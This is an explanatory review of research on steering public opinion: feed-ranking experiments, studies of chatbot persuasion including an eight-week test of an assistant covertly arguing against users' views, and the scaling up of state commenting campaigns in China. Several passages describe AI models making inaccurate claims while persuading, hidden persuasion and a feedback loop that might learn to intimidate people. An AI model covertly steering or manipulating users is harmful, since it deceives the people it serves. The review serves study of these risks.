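Piccardi and colleagues altered X's ranking, while Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the ranking that X itself used in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

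Turning the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events 0.12 SD more conservative, on an index that included the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. It also raised engagement by 0.14 SD. Turning it off changed none of the attitudes. Neither switch significantly affected affective polarization or life satisfaction. Turning the algorithm on had an estimated effect of 0.033 SD on dissatisfaction, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of about 1,200.

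The one-way effect is probably due to whom people followed. The algorithm showed posts from political activists 27% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organisations 58% less often. Users who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who goes back to the chronological feed keeps following those accounts, so the effect remains. People who had chosen the chronological feed also differ from other users. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after reweighting the sample for age, education and similar traits, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

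### Why the results differ

Piccardi and colleagues reported anger in points. Assuming people's answers on such a scale have a standard deviation of about 25 points, five points is about 0.2 SD.

| Change to the feed | People | Length | What researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts, Kramer and colleagues | 689,003 in both experiments | 1 week | Positive words in own posts | 0.02 SD fewer |
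| Chronological order, Guess and colleagues | Consenting Facebook and Instagram users | 3 months | Political attitudes | None detected |
| No Facebook, Allcott and colleagues | 19,857 | 5 extra weeks | Happiness, depression, anxiety | 0.060 SD better |
| No Instagram, Allcott and colleagues | 15,585 | 5 extra weeks | Happiness, depression, anxiety | 0.041 SD better |
| Fewer hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues | 727 | 7 days | Anger while scrolling | About 0.2 SD less |
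| Same experiment | 727 | Day after | Emotions over the past week | None detected |
| X's algorithm on, Gauthier and colleagues | About 1,200 | 7 weeks | Life satisfaction | None detected |
| Same experiment | About 1,200 | 7 weeks | Political views | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Five re-rankings, Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | 6 months | Well-being | None detected |
| Same experiment | 9,386 | 6 months | Affective polarization | 0.027 SD less |

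Much of the variation in results comes from what people were reading before the experiment began. Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who had been using it and found no effect, as did the half of the X experiment that made the same change. Their result is consistent with an algorithm that had affected people years earlier, but equally consistent with one that never had much effect. The feed's content also matters. Politics made up about 6% of what people viewed on Facebook in 2020, according to a figure that Allcott and colleagues cite. Piccardi and colleagues screened their participants for political feeds. Politics made up 32% of what these participants viewed, and a third of that was hostile, so re-ranking had more to remove.

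The experiments also differed in how much they changed what people saw. Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media on their phones, so participants presumably saw many unaltered posts on the same day. Deactivation is a larger and less selective change because it removes everything, good and bad. In a longer experiment, small effects have time to build up, but people also have time to adjust, and Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users settle down after about three months.

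The experiments also asked different questions. A slider in the middle of a feed measures anger at that minute, while a survey about the past four weeks measures a mood that also reflects everything else that happened in that time. Answers to a question about life satisfaction hardly change except after a major event. An experiment can therefore find, without contradiction, that a post made people angry and that a week of such posts did not affect how they remembered the week. Self-reports are also limited because participants know they are in a study and may give the answer they think the researchers want. Behaviour such as word choice avoids that problem but is a poor guide to feeling.

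### From a small average to a population

Small effects can still involve many people. In the Facebook deactivation experiment, the average answer to the question about happiness rose by 0.053 points on a scale from 0 ("never") to 4 ("all of the time"). The average would rise by the same amount if 5.3% of users moved up one step, for instance from "sometimes" to "often", and nobody else moved. On a platform with 100 million users, 5.3% is 5.3 million people.

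The estimate from the same experiment changes if everybody's mood is assumed to have improved by the same 0.060 SD. If moods follow a bell curve, the share of people below the line that used to mark the worst-off 5% would then fall to about 4.4%, or roughly 590,000 fewer people in a very low mood. The average improvement is compatible with both assumptions, and also with a large benefit to a few people.

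Kramer and colleagues made a similar argument in 2014, writing that an effect of 0.001 SD would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions in Facebook posts every day. That 0.001 is probably a misprint for 0.01, and scaling an effect up to a large population also scales up any error in it. For two groups of equal size, the effect in SD is about 2t/√N, where t is the test statistic and N the number of people. The paper reports t = 2.71 and N of about 310,000, which gives 0.01. The same formula reproduces the paper's other three effect sizes.

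Even with the right figure, the multiplication depends on several assumptions. One is that the people in the experiment resemble everyone else. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and 19,857 ended up in the analysis. Allcott and colleagues weighted them to match the wider group on politics, education and platform use, but weighting can't correct for whatever makes someone willing to give up Facebook for $25 a week. The result also applies only to people who used Facebook for at least 15 minutes a day. If 40% of a platform's users spent less time on it than that and would have felt no effect, the 5.3 million would fall to 3.2 million.

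The multiplication also leaves out the effects users have on one another. Each of these experiments changed some people's feeds while most of their friends carried on as before. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) studied millions of Facebook users and found that rain changed the emotional content of people's posts and also of posts by their friends in other cities, where it was not raining. This study also measured what people write, but if feelings spread in the same way, multiplying would undercount the total. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than theirs, partly because politicians and journalists would adapt to the new ranking, but their design could not measure that. The benefit of leaving Facebook might also be quite different if all of someone's friends left at once.

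An estimate of the total effect on a population also assumes that the effect lasts as long as the feed change does. The only experiment that recorded anger as it happened found no difference in emotions the day after the study ended, so an operator would have to keep re-ranking feeds to keep the gain.

Steering public mood also requires an effect in the desired direction. Deactivation studies measure the effect of losing a platform, and the X experiment suggests that adding something to a feed does not simply reverse the effect of removing it. The in-feed experiments are closer to what someone steering public mood would do, and they changed only anger and sadness. Their results give an official some reason to hope for a less angry town, but not for a contented one.

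Events may also affect mood more than feed ranking does. Around the 2020 election, mood in the deactivation experiment's control groups fell by 0.07 to 0.09 SD, more than leaving either platform improved it. Mood in a town that has gone four days without water has probably fallen much further, and none of these teams tested re-ranking on people during a local emergency.

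## What persuasion experiments show about language models

The feed experiments changed which posts by other people a user saw. An operator with a language model can also write the messages and answer everyone who replies. In the town without water, one member of the mayor's staff could have a chatbot talk to 5,000 residents in an evening about why the repair is slow, drawing on each resident's earlier complaints. Researchers have tested at length how well models persuade. They have done less testing of whether giving a model information about its audience makes it more persuasive, and have mostly found small gains from doing so.

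### What a nine-minute chat changes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest study of persuasion by language models. The researchers paid 76,977 British adults to chat with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The average chat raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A 200-word message from GPT-4o, with no chance to reply, raised it by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model raised it by 2.9 points more than the message did. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o chats remained.

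*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, tested whether chatbots could change voters' ratings of candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, according to Science in Poland. Scientific American reports that the study also included about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. In those countries, opposition supporters shifted by up to 10 points and roughly one in ten respondents changed the vote they said they would cast, according to *Studies* (2025), a news agency report in The Star. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia).

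Models now also beat skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved the people they talked to by 8.3 points, and the models moved people by 4.6 points more. The debaters still trailed after being coached against the AI. They matched it only when the team slowed it to their own pace, about 50 words every 90 seconds instead of nearly 300 words in under a second.

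The model's advantage therefore seems to come more from how much it can write, and how quickly, than from eloquence. This may help explain why *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pooled earlier comparisons of messages by models and by people, found a difference in persuasiveness of only 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Older models were also weaker.

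Campaign advertisements are a more realistic comparison for chatbots than debaters are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, showed some Americans a video arguing for lower college fees for immigrants without legal status, and had others discuss the issue with a chatbot. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the typical chatbot user read about 600 words and typed 68, which few voters would do for a campaign without being paid. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports on two other experiments, in which persuading a voter cost an estimated $48 to $75 by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. Traditional methods still reached large numbers of people more easily.

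### More claims, and more false ones

In the *Science* study, a model was most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence. That prompt moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on storytelling or moral appeals were less persuasive. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

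The claims also became less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the facts prompt, compared with 78% under the others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, and those who started out opposed by 26.5. In those conditions, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. On average, it made fewer than six, of which 16% were inaccurate.

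The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the team told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so an honest campaign could be about as effective as a dishonest one. But its audience would give it little credit for honesty. In the debating study, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims they had heard (a correlation of 0.05). Telling a model to stay truthful may also not be enough to keep it accurate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) observes that the chatbots' facts were not always accurate, especially when they argued for right-wing positions.

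Chen and colleagues found that the facts prompt helped Claude and Grok slightly but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. An operator would have to test the prompt on the model it planned to use.

### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion in a survey may never lead to a vote. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots can change behaviour by asking 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a chat with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

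The methods that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting people to sign a petition. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. The facts prompt was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies at getting signatures. Most of the change in opinion came from people who had not supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did.

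Opinions can change without changing votes, but that should not reassure anyone much, because a campaign that changes nobody's mind may still get its sympathisers to act. However, a signature takes only a minute, and none of these experiments recorded an actual vote.

The effects also fade. In September 2026, 2,782 participants in the debating study gave their views again, typically ten months after the conversation. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, the models had raised far more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers had, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. A government would therefore have to keep talking to people to maintain their support, though a short-lived effect might be enough to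 get it through a bad fortnight.

### What a profile of the listener adds

Monitoring data could let a model fit its argument to the person. The *Science* study tested this in three ways. It gave models the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it, trained models on conversations labelled with this information and nine facts such as age and party, and trained a program to pick the reply most likely to persuade someone with that profile. Hackenburg and colleagues report that together these methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 without personalisation, a gain of about 5%, and that no method added more than one point. A campaign would get the same total effect by using its general argument on 105 people instead of 100, without keeping personal data on any of them.

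*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The best-known contrary result is in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, where GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had basic information about its opponent. The *Science* study is much larger and covers more models and more ways of using a profile, so it gives a better estimate of the gain from personalisation.

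Knowing someone's mood might help a persuader more than knowing their age or party, since mood changes and a good persuader adjusts to it. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets. GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion each person held, and in some conversations it secretly received their heart rate and pupil size after each turn. Before participants learned of the sensing, they rated the conversations with these signals 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and those without 2.33. Over the whole experiment, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

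The sample is tiny, and the model that received the signals was also instructed to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the data from that of the instructions, and it didn't check whether the model inferred feelings correctly. A monitoring office would have much worse data than a headset provides, usually a label on something the person posted days ago. Even a fairly good classifier can be wrong about half the posts it flags, so a message written to soothe angry people would often go to people who were not angry.

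Monitoring could be more useful for choosing whom to approach. The petition experiments suggest that a campaign should argue with opponents and ask supporters to act, and a stance label distinguishes the two groups. None of these studies used labels from people's posts to choose an audience, so the size of this gain is unknown.

### Choosing the message before sending it

Campaigns have long tested slogans on small groups. A synthetic public can stand in for the group if the campaign shows the message to some of the personas and not to others. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) tested this approach with GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments on Americans, with 476 measured effects. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, about as good as human forecasters' predictions or better.

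According to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, Ashokkumar led the version that *Nature* later published. In that version, the predictions systematically overstated the size of effects. This matters little to a campaign that only wants to know which of ten messages is best. The lower correlations for large studies that compare many messages or treatments side by side matter more, because those studies are closer to the choice a campaign faces.

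The *Science* study tested prediction in live conversations, using a model trained on 56,283 chats to estimate how far each possible reply would shift the listener. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. For two models that anyone can download, this added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3. For commercial models, the gain averaged 0.6 points. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that appeared in the "Qianyue" code, rose from about 6 points to 9 and matched a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. An operator banned from ChatGPT would therefore still have a persuasive model. The gain came from training on a record of which arguments had changed people's minds, and this record helped more than the personal profiles did.

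### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Every large effect described so far comes from people whom researchers paid to discuss a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search and voice, had registered voters in three American states use it for a month, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive chat on the topic at the end.

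Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open chat moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the result by 1 percentage point, which could easily be zero, and the open chat would shift it by 21 points.

Part of the reason was that openings were rare. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks just a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the team added an economics story to every user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end 60% had encountered it. Passing remarks were also evidently much less persuasive than ten minutes of argument. Among users who did hear the assigned argument, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 SD, a fifth of the effect of the open chat. Users whose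 habits gave the assistant more openings heard the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded.

Users rated the assistant as more biased and more inclined to persuade than the control group did. They were also less willing to keep using or recommend it, although their trust and actual use did not fall. The differences were small, around 0.12 SD, but Velez and colleagues had told the assistant to be restrained. A company whose assistant argued harder would persuade more people but risk losing more customers.

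The experiment is good evidence that paid surveys exaggerate what a chatbot can do covertly. But it covers only one issue, which the team chose because few people have firm views on it, and participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. The assistant also had to wait for its subject to come up, whereas an operator with monitoring data could look for people who are already discussing it. In the town without water, everyone is already discussing the shortage, but after four days they also have strong feelings about it, and Velez and colleagues would expect even smaller effects on an issue that people care about.

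In the experiments described here, people heard from only one side's chatbot. If both sides used equally good models, the effects might cancel out, or the side that spoke last might have the advantage. A rival can also call a chatbot biased to make it less persuasive, an effect reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. A government that can delete its opponents' posts has less to fear from rival chatbots and accusations of bias.

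### The closed loop, link by link

The evidence for the parts of a closed loop is uneven.

| Link | Evidence | State of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Read the mood from posts | Models label clear posts about as well as careful untrained readers; the test of whether their totals follow opinion over time was inconclusive | Partly tested |
| Predict which message will work | Correlation of 0.85 with survey experiments; 2.3 points from picking the best reply in open models | Tested in surveys and paid chats |
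| Fit the message to the person | Less than 1 point from traits and opinions; one study of 24 people for bodily signals | Tested for traits, barely for mood |
| Reach people covertly | 60% of users in eight weeks, mostly in brief mentions | Tested once |
| Change opinions | 9.4 points in paid chats; 0.034 SD in ordinary use | Well tested in paid chats, once in ordinary use |
| Change feelings | Re-ranked feeds altered anger within moments; the large chatbot studies measured opinions and actions | Untested for chatbots at scale |
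| Measure again and adjust | Velez and colleagues measured exposure and changed their platform midway | Tested for exposure, only argued for mood |

None of these studies ran the whole loop, and no one can estimate its strength by adding up the best result for each link, because those results come from different settings. Even if the 5% gain from personalisation carried over, it would raise the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion only from 0.034 SD to about 0.036 SD. A more effective loop would mostly need better access to people, which platforms and the companies that run popular chatbots already have.

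The last link could also go wrong unnoticed, because the mayor's dashboard can't distinguish reassured residents from frightened ones. A system that adjusted its messages based on the dashboard might learn to intimidate people.

### Which influence is legitimate

People often change their minds for good reasons, and a chatbot that explains why a repair takes a week may be helping the town. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a standard for telling good influence from bad, based on deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens give their views, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and give their views again. People who disagree about the right answer on tax may still agree that this is a fair way to reach one. If talking to a model shifts opinion in the same directions as deliberation does, that counts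 in the model's favour.

Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls with one of six models, which had no instructions to persuade. Average opinion tended to shift in the same directions as in the polls, while a control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern. Deliberation had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the chats did not change it. The researchers suggest that models may flatter users by agreeing with them, while a room of strangers does not, but they did not test this.

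The benchmark has a serious gap when it comes to covert steering, because it compares where opinions end up, not how they got there. One of its 65 proposals is a basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult. In the eight-week experiment, hidden instructions had the assistant argue for a basic income with some users and against it with others. If deliberation moves people either way on that proposal, half of this covert persuasion pushed in the direction the benchmark rewards. Hewitt and colleagues accept that matching results do not imply matching mechanisms, and they advise against training models to score well on the benchmark. They also concede that experts have to choose the briefing material for a deliberative poll, and that no choice is free of bias.

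A standard for covert steering would therefore also have to cover whether people knew who was talking to them and why. The mayor's chatbot would meet that requirement if it named the council and said its purpose was to defend the repair schedule. The open chat on basic income moved opinion ten times as far as the hidden one, so a campaign with a decent case may lose little influence by being honest about itself. Whether a campaign should make a town calmer is harder to decide, and deliberative polls don't help because they record what people think of proposals, not how they feel.

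## What observational studies show about states that steer opinion

Governments were steering opinion online long before they could use chatbots to do it. They don't let researchers run controlled experiments with their propaganda, so researchers rely on observational data. They collect the posts that censors delete and the comments that officials write, and try to infer the government's purpose. Much of the best evidence comes from China.

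### What Chinese censors deleted

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, built a system that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could reach them. They compared the posts that were later removed with those that stayed up, in 85 topic areas. Posts attacking the state, its leaders or its policies, even viciously, were no more likely to be removed than other posts. The censors mainly removed posts that might lead people to act together, whether those posts supported or opposed the state. In the town with the broken water main, censors following this pattern would leave up a post calling the mayor a thief but remove one asking everyone to gather outside the town hall, even to thank her.

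Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, object that many of the sampled posts appeared while the state was asking the public to criticise its draft policies. Suppose censors delete 10% of ordinary posts, 20% of uninvited criticism and no invited criticism. If half the criticism in a sample is invited, the overall deletion rate for criticism is 10%, the same as for ordinary posts, which hides the higher rate for uninvited criticism. After reanalysing the data and studying leaked censorship orders, they recommend a more cautious version of the 2013 thesis. The download also missed posts that automatic filters blocked before publication and anything people were too afraid to write.

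### The Zhanggong emails

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. In the emails, local officials claimed credit for comments they had posted while posing as ordinary citizens. Chinese internet users call these commenters the 50-cent party, after a rumour that they earn half a yuan per comment.

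King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 of these comments. More than 200 government agencies, including the tax bureau and the sports bureau, contributed 99.3% of them. The researchers found no evidence that the writers were paid per comment, and strong signs that people, not bots, wrote the comments.

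Journalists and most scholars had assumed that people who post comments for the Chinese government argued with its critics. In a random sample of 200 such comments, King and colleagues found none that argued with critics or taunted foreign countries. They estimated that about 80% of the whole set was cheerleading, such as praise for revolutionary martyrs. The comments came in bursts, often around holidays or political meetings when officials feared protests. On the day of riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the propaganda office circulated three popular posts about the violence at 5:30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it had reported hundreds of new comments on subjects such as local economic development. The researchers concluded that the aim was to change the subject.

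To find government writers outside Zhanggong without reading the comments, the researchers searched for Weibo accounts that had ten or fewer followers and had commented on or forwarded a county government's posts. In a random sample of 100 counties, 64% of the posts from these accounts were cheerleading and about 4% were arguments. Posing as ordinary users, the researchers then messaged some account holders, praised a comment and asked whether the writer had any experience of "online commenting". Among the suspected government writers, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known writers from the leaked emails and 19% of other Weibo users.

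The match between 59% and 57% is good evidence that most of the suspects were government writers. But only 6.5% of the people the researchers messaged replied, and the researchers withheld the sample size to protect those involved, so readers cannot calculate the margin of error.

### How 43,757 comments became 448 million

The best-known result of the study is that Chinese officials write about 448 million such comments a year. It scales up from one district in these steps:

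| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the emails over 365 days | Direct count | 30,215 |
| All such comments in Zhanggong | × 1,031 suspected accounts in the district ÷ 202 of them in the emails | 154,216 |
| Comments per internet user in Zhanggong | ÷ about 290,000 users | 0.531 |
| Comments in Jiangxi province | × about 20 million users | 10.65 million |
| Comments per internet user in Jiangxi | ÷ 14.68 million users | 0.7255 |
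| Comments in China | × 617.58 million users | 448 million |

The table uses two different counts of Jiangxi's internet users. The first, 20 million, comes from applying national rates of internet use to the province. Using either count in both rows would give about 328 million comments for China. The higher total is defensible if we also assume that national rates overstate internet use in Zhanggong. The first multiplication matters more, because it raises the total fivefold based on Weibo accounts that produced only 1.6% of the leaked comments. King and colleagues give no margin of error and set out their assumptions so that others can change them. The figure is best read as "hundreds of millions".

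They also write that officials fabricate about 1 in every 178 posts on commercial sites. By their own figures, 212 million of the comments went to those sites, which carried about 80 billion posts, so the share is closer to 1 in 380. Because the comments came in bursts, they would be more visible than if they were spread evenly.

The finding that the posts mostly cheerlead rather than argue is better supported than the estimate of their total number. Officials might have reported only their most cheerful posts, so the researchers also downloaded 167,977 posts from accounts named in the emails. In that sample, the share of cheerleading fell to 51% and the share of argument rose to 6%, which weakens the original finding slightly but doesn't overturn it. Other bodies, such as the police, may write different kinds of posts.

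It is less certain that the comments were meant to distract. A tax clerk who had to write comments but had no interest in the task would also produce slogans. Of the leaked comments whose location is known, 53% were on government websites, which seem a poor place to distract an angry crowd. The timing of the bursts favours King and colleagues' explanation, but both explanations can be true. The researchers say they could not measure how distracting the comments were.

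### The campaign against gloom

The 2013 study suggested that gloomy posts were fairly safe from censorship unless people organised around them. On 22 September 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, began a two-month campaign against what the China Media Project translates as the "malicious incitement of negative emotions". *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments*, a report by the Chinese news outlet Newsgd, lists targets that many governments would want removed, such as forged disaster warnings and footage of self-harm. It also lists the opinions that "hard work is useless" and "education is useless", and memes in which people belittle themselves.

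None of those opinions is a call to gather. Either the policy has changed since 2013, or the original finding was too broad, or leaders now see low spirits as an early stage of protest. David Bandurski of the China Media Project favours something like the last explanation, telling the *New York Times* that the leadership worries such feelings "might be infectious" (Kuo, in *Cheer up, or else. China cracks down on the haters and cynics*). Repeating the 2013 download during a campaign would help show which explanation is right.

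Wang (2025), in *Beijing’s War on ‘Negative Energy’*, argues that the criteria were so vague that platforms throttled or deleted posts indiscriminately to be safe. Kuo reports that Weibo suspended more than 1,200 accounts for spreading "rumors" about the economy and welfare programmes. According to Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025), platforms also promoted stories of people overcoming adversity, while accounts that recommended "lying flat", or opting out of the rat race, disappeared.

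Zhang Xuefeng, an education influencer with 65 million followers, had often talked about how hard it was for graduates to find jobs. According to Wang, Zhang lost all his accounts on the campaign's first day and got them back a month later, with no explanation either time. In his first livestream after returning, he said that every university major "has great potential".

Cowhig (2026), in *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items*, translates an article by Zhuang Rongwen, the director of China's internet regulator. Zhuang reports that more than 60 campaigns between 2021 and 2025 removed 828 million items, or about 450,000 a day, and acted against 170 million accounts. He writes that the campaigns "effectively curbed" unhealthy tendencies online, but the totals cannot show that, because they would rise if censors became stricter or if people posted more of what censors dislike.

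A year after the campaign, pessimistic posts were still popular. 阿波罗新闻网's *中国年轻人看不到未来 “悲观反讽”全面爆发* (2026), which credits the *New York Times*, describes a half-serious video guide to surviving homelessness that drew more than six million views on Bilibili. Other users mocked the government's message in sarcastic comments under official posts, where the government's own audience would see them. Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li who follows Chinese online opinion, said pessimistic posts had grown "exponentially" that year, though this was an impression rather than a count. The campaign may have failed, or it may have kept the mood from getting even worse, given that official youth unemployment stood at 17.9% in July 2026.

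### Posing as Americans worried about power bills

Li was also a target of a network described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026). The operators asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, for comments and images in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds, arguing that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. They had it draw comic strips about the auctions that set prices for generating capacity, based on a genuine report in a regional newspaper. Accounts on X, which OpenAI thinks were probably fake, then posted the results beside links to real news stories. The operators also asked for insults aimed at Li, which ChatGPT refused to write.

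OpenAI judges that the operators were probably on a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments, but it names neither the company nor the provinces. OpenAI bases part of its account on work reports that the operators uploaded or asked ChatGPT to polish.

Chinese firms already sell software that assigns tasks and talking points to human commenters. One team that used ChatGPT wanted to automate further steps. It asked for code to log in to accounts and manage interactions across several platforms, and used ChatGPT to tidy lists of usernames for spreadsheets. In one report, the team planned lifelike Facebook personas, backup accounts, paid advertisements and repeated testing of topics and audiences. This would be a closed loop if anyone carried out the plan, though people were still choosing the themes and requesting the comments.

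OpenAI found no evidence that the data-centre campaign spread beyond the network's own activity, and concluded that the campaign had gained little authentic engagement. It did not publish view counts. It rated a related campaign about tariffs and technology Category One, the lowest level on a scale of how far influence operations spread.

OpenAI has a stake in this case, because it depends on data centres and the network was attacking them. Many Americans sincerely make the same complaint about electricity prices. Finding some fake complainants is not evidence for or against the complaint, and a company or official could misuse the finding to dismiss real ones. The case also limits how far the 2017 findings can be generalised, because officials in Zhanggong avoided controversy when writing for Chinese readers, while these operators sought it abroad.

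### Why effects are hard to measure

A government office can count the comments its staff post because they report them. Measuring the comments' effect requires knowing what people would have thought without them, which is hard because officials usually act when opinion is already changing. Suppose posts about a riot fall from 1,000 to 400 a day after a burst of patriotic comments. The comments may have distracted people, or people may have lost interest, as they do with most news.

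Researchers have come closest to measuring effects in the case of the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company with ties to the Kremlin that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) reports a study that surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the campaign and identified which of the agency's posts could have appeared in their feeds. Only 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

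This study is better evidence than a count of posts because it follows the same people over time. But it covers only Twitter, and a sample of that size could miss a small effect on a few voters. The agency also did not assign its posts at random, so people who saw many of them may have differed from others in ways the surveys did not record.

To do better, researchers need something that changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their mood, such as a staggered roll-out. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compares American colleges that got Facebook at different dates, and finds that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. A commenting programme that started in some counties before others for administrative reasons would allow the same comparison. A possible starting point is Zhanggong, where King and colleagues found that officials created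 156 commenting accounts in the month of a 2014 speech by Xi Jinping on internet control, compared with an average of about eight. King and colleagues used the jump as evidence of orders from the top and did not test its effect on readers.

Researchers could also use an interruption, such as an outage or a holiday, to measure a campaign's effect. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) compares Donald Trump's betting odds with the Russian holidays on which trolls posted less. The design is the right kind, but betting odds reflect traders' expectations, not voters' opinions. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) studies China's abrupt block on Instagram in 2014. The block led many users to install software to get around censorship, and some went on to read about banned political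 subjects, presumably the opposite of what the state wanted.

Leaked posting schedules are a third possible source of evidence. The Zhanggong archive gives the dates of thousands of comments, but the comments were timed around riots and holidays, so simply comparing opinion before and after them would mislead. A researcher would need comments that officials had planned for one day but posted on another for an unrelated reason, such as a computer failure. The researcher would also have to measure opinion with something other than public posts, such as an anonymous survey, because people may stop posting without changing their minds.

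### The forecast of AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that software could soon take over the work of the human commenters. They define a swarm as many AI personas that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal, vary their wording and adapt to people's replies with little human supervision. They mainly fear that swarms could create a false consensus. For example, if forty apparently unconnected neighbours all say that the water shortage is exaggerated, a resident may doubt her own view even if none of them gives a good argument.

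Some evidence supports the article's forecast. GoLaxy has experimented with comments that no person approves. The operators in OpenAI's June report wanted credible long-term personas, automated logins and continual testing, which are several of the things a swarm needs. Swarms would also remove the limit seen in Zhanggong, where officials had to spend time on each comment.

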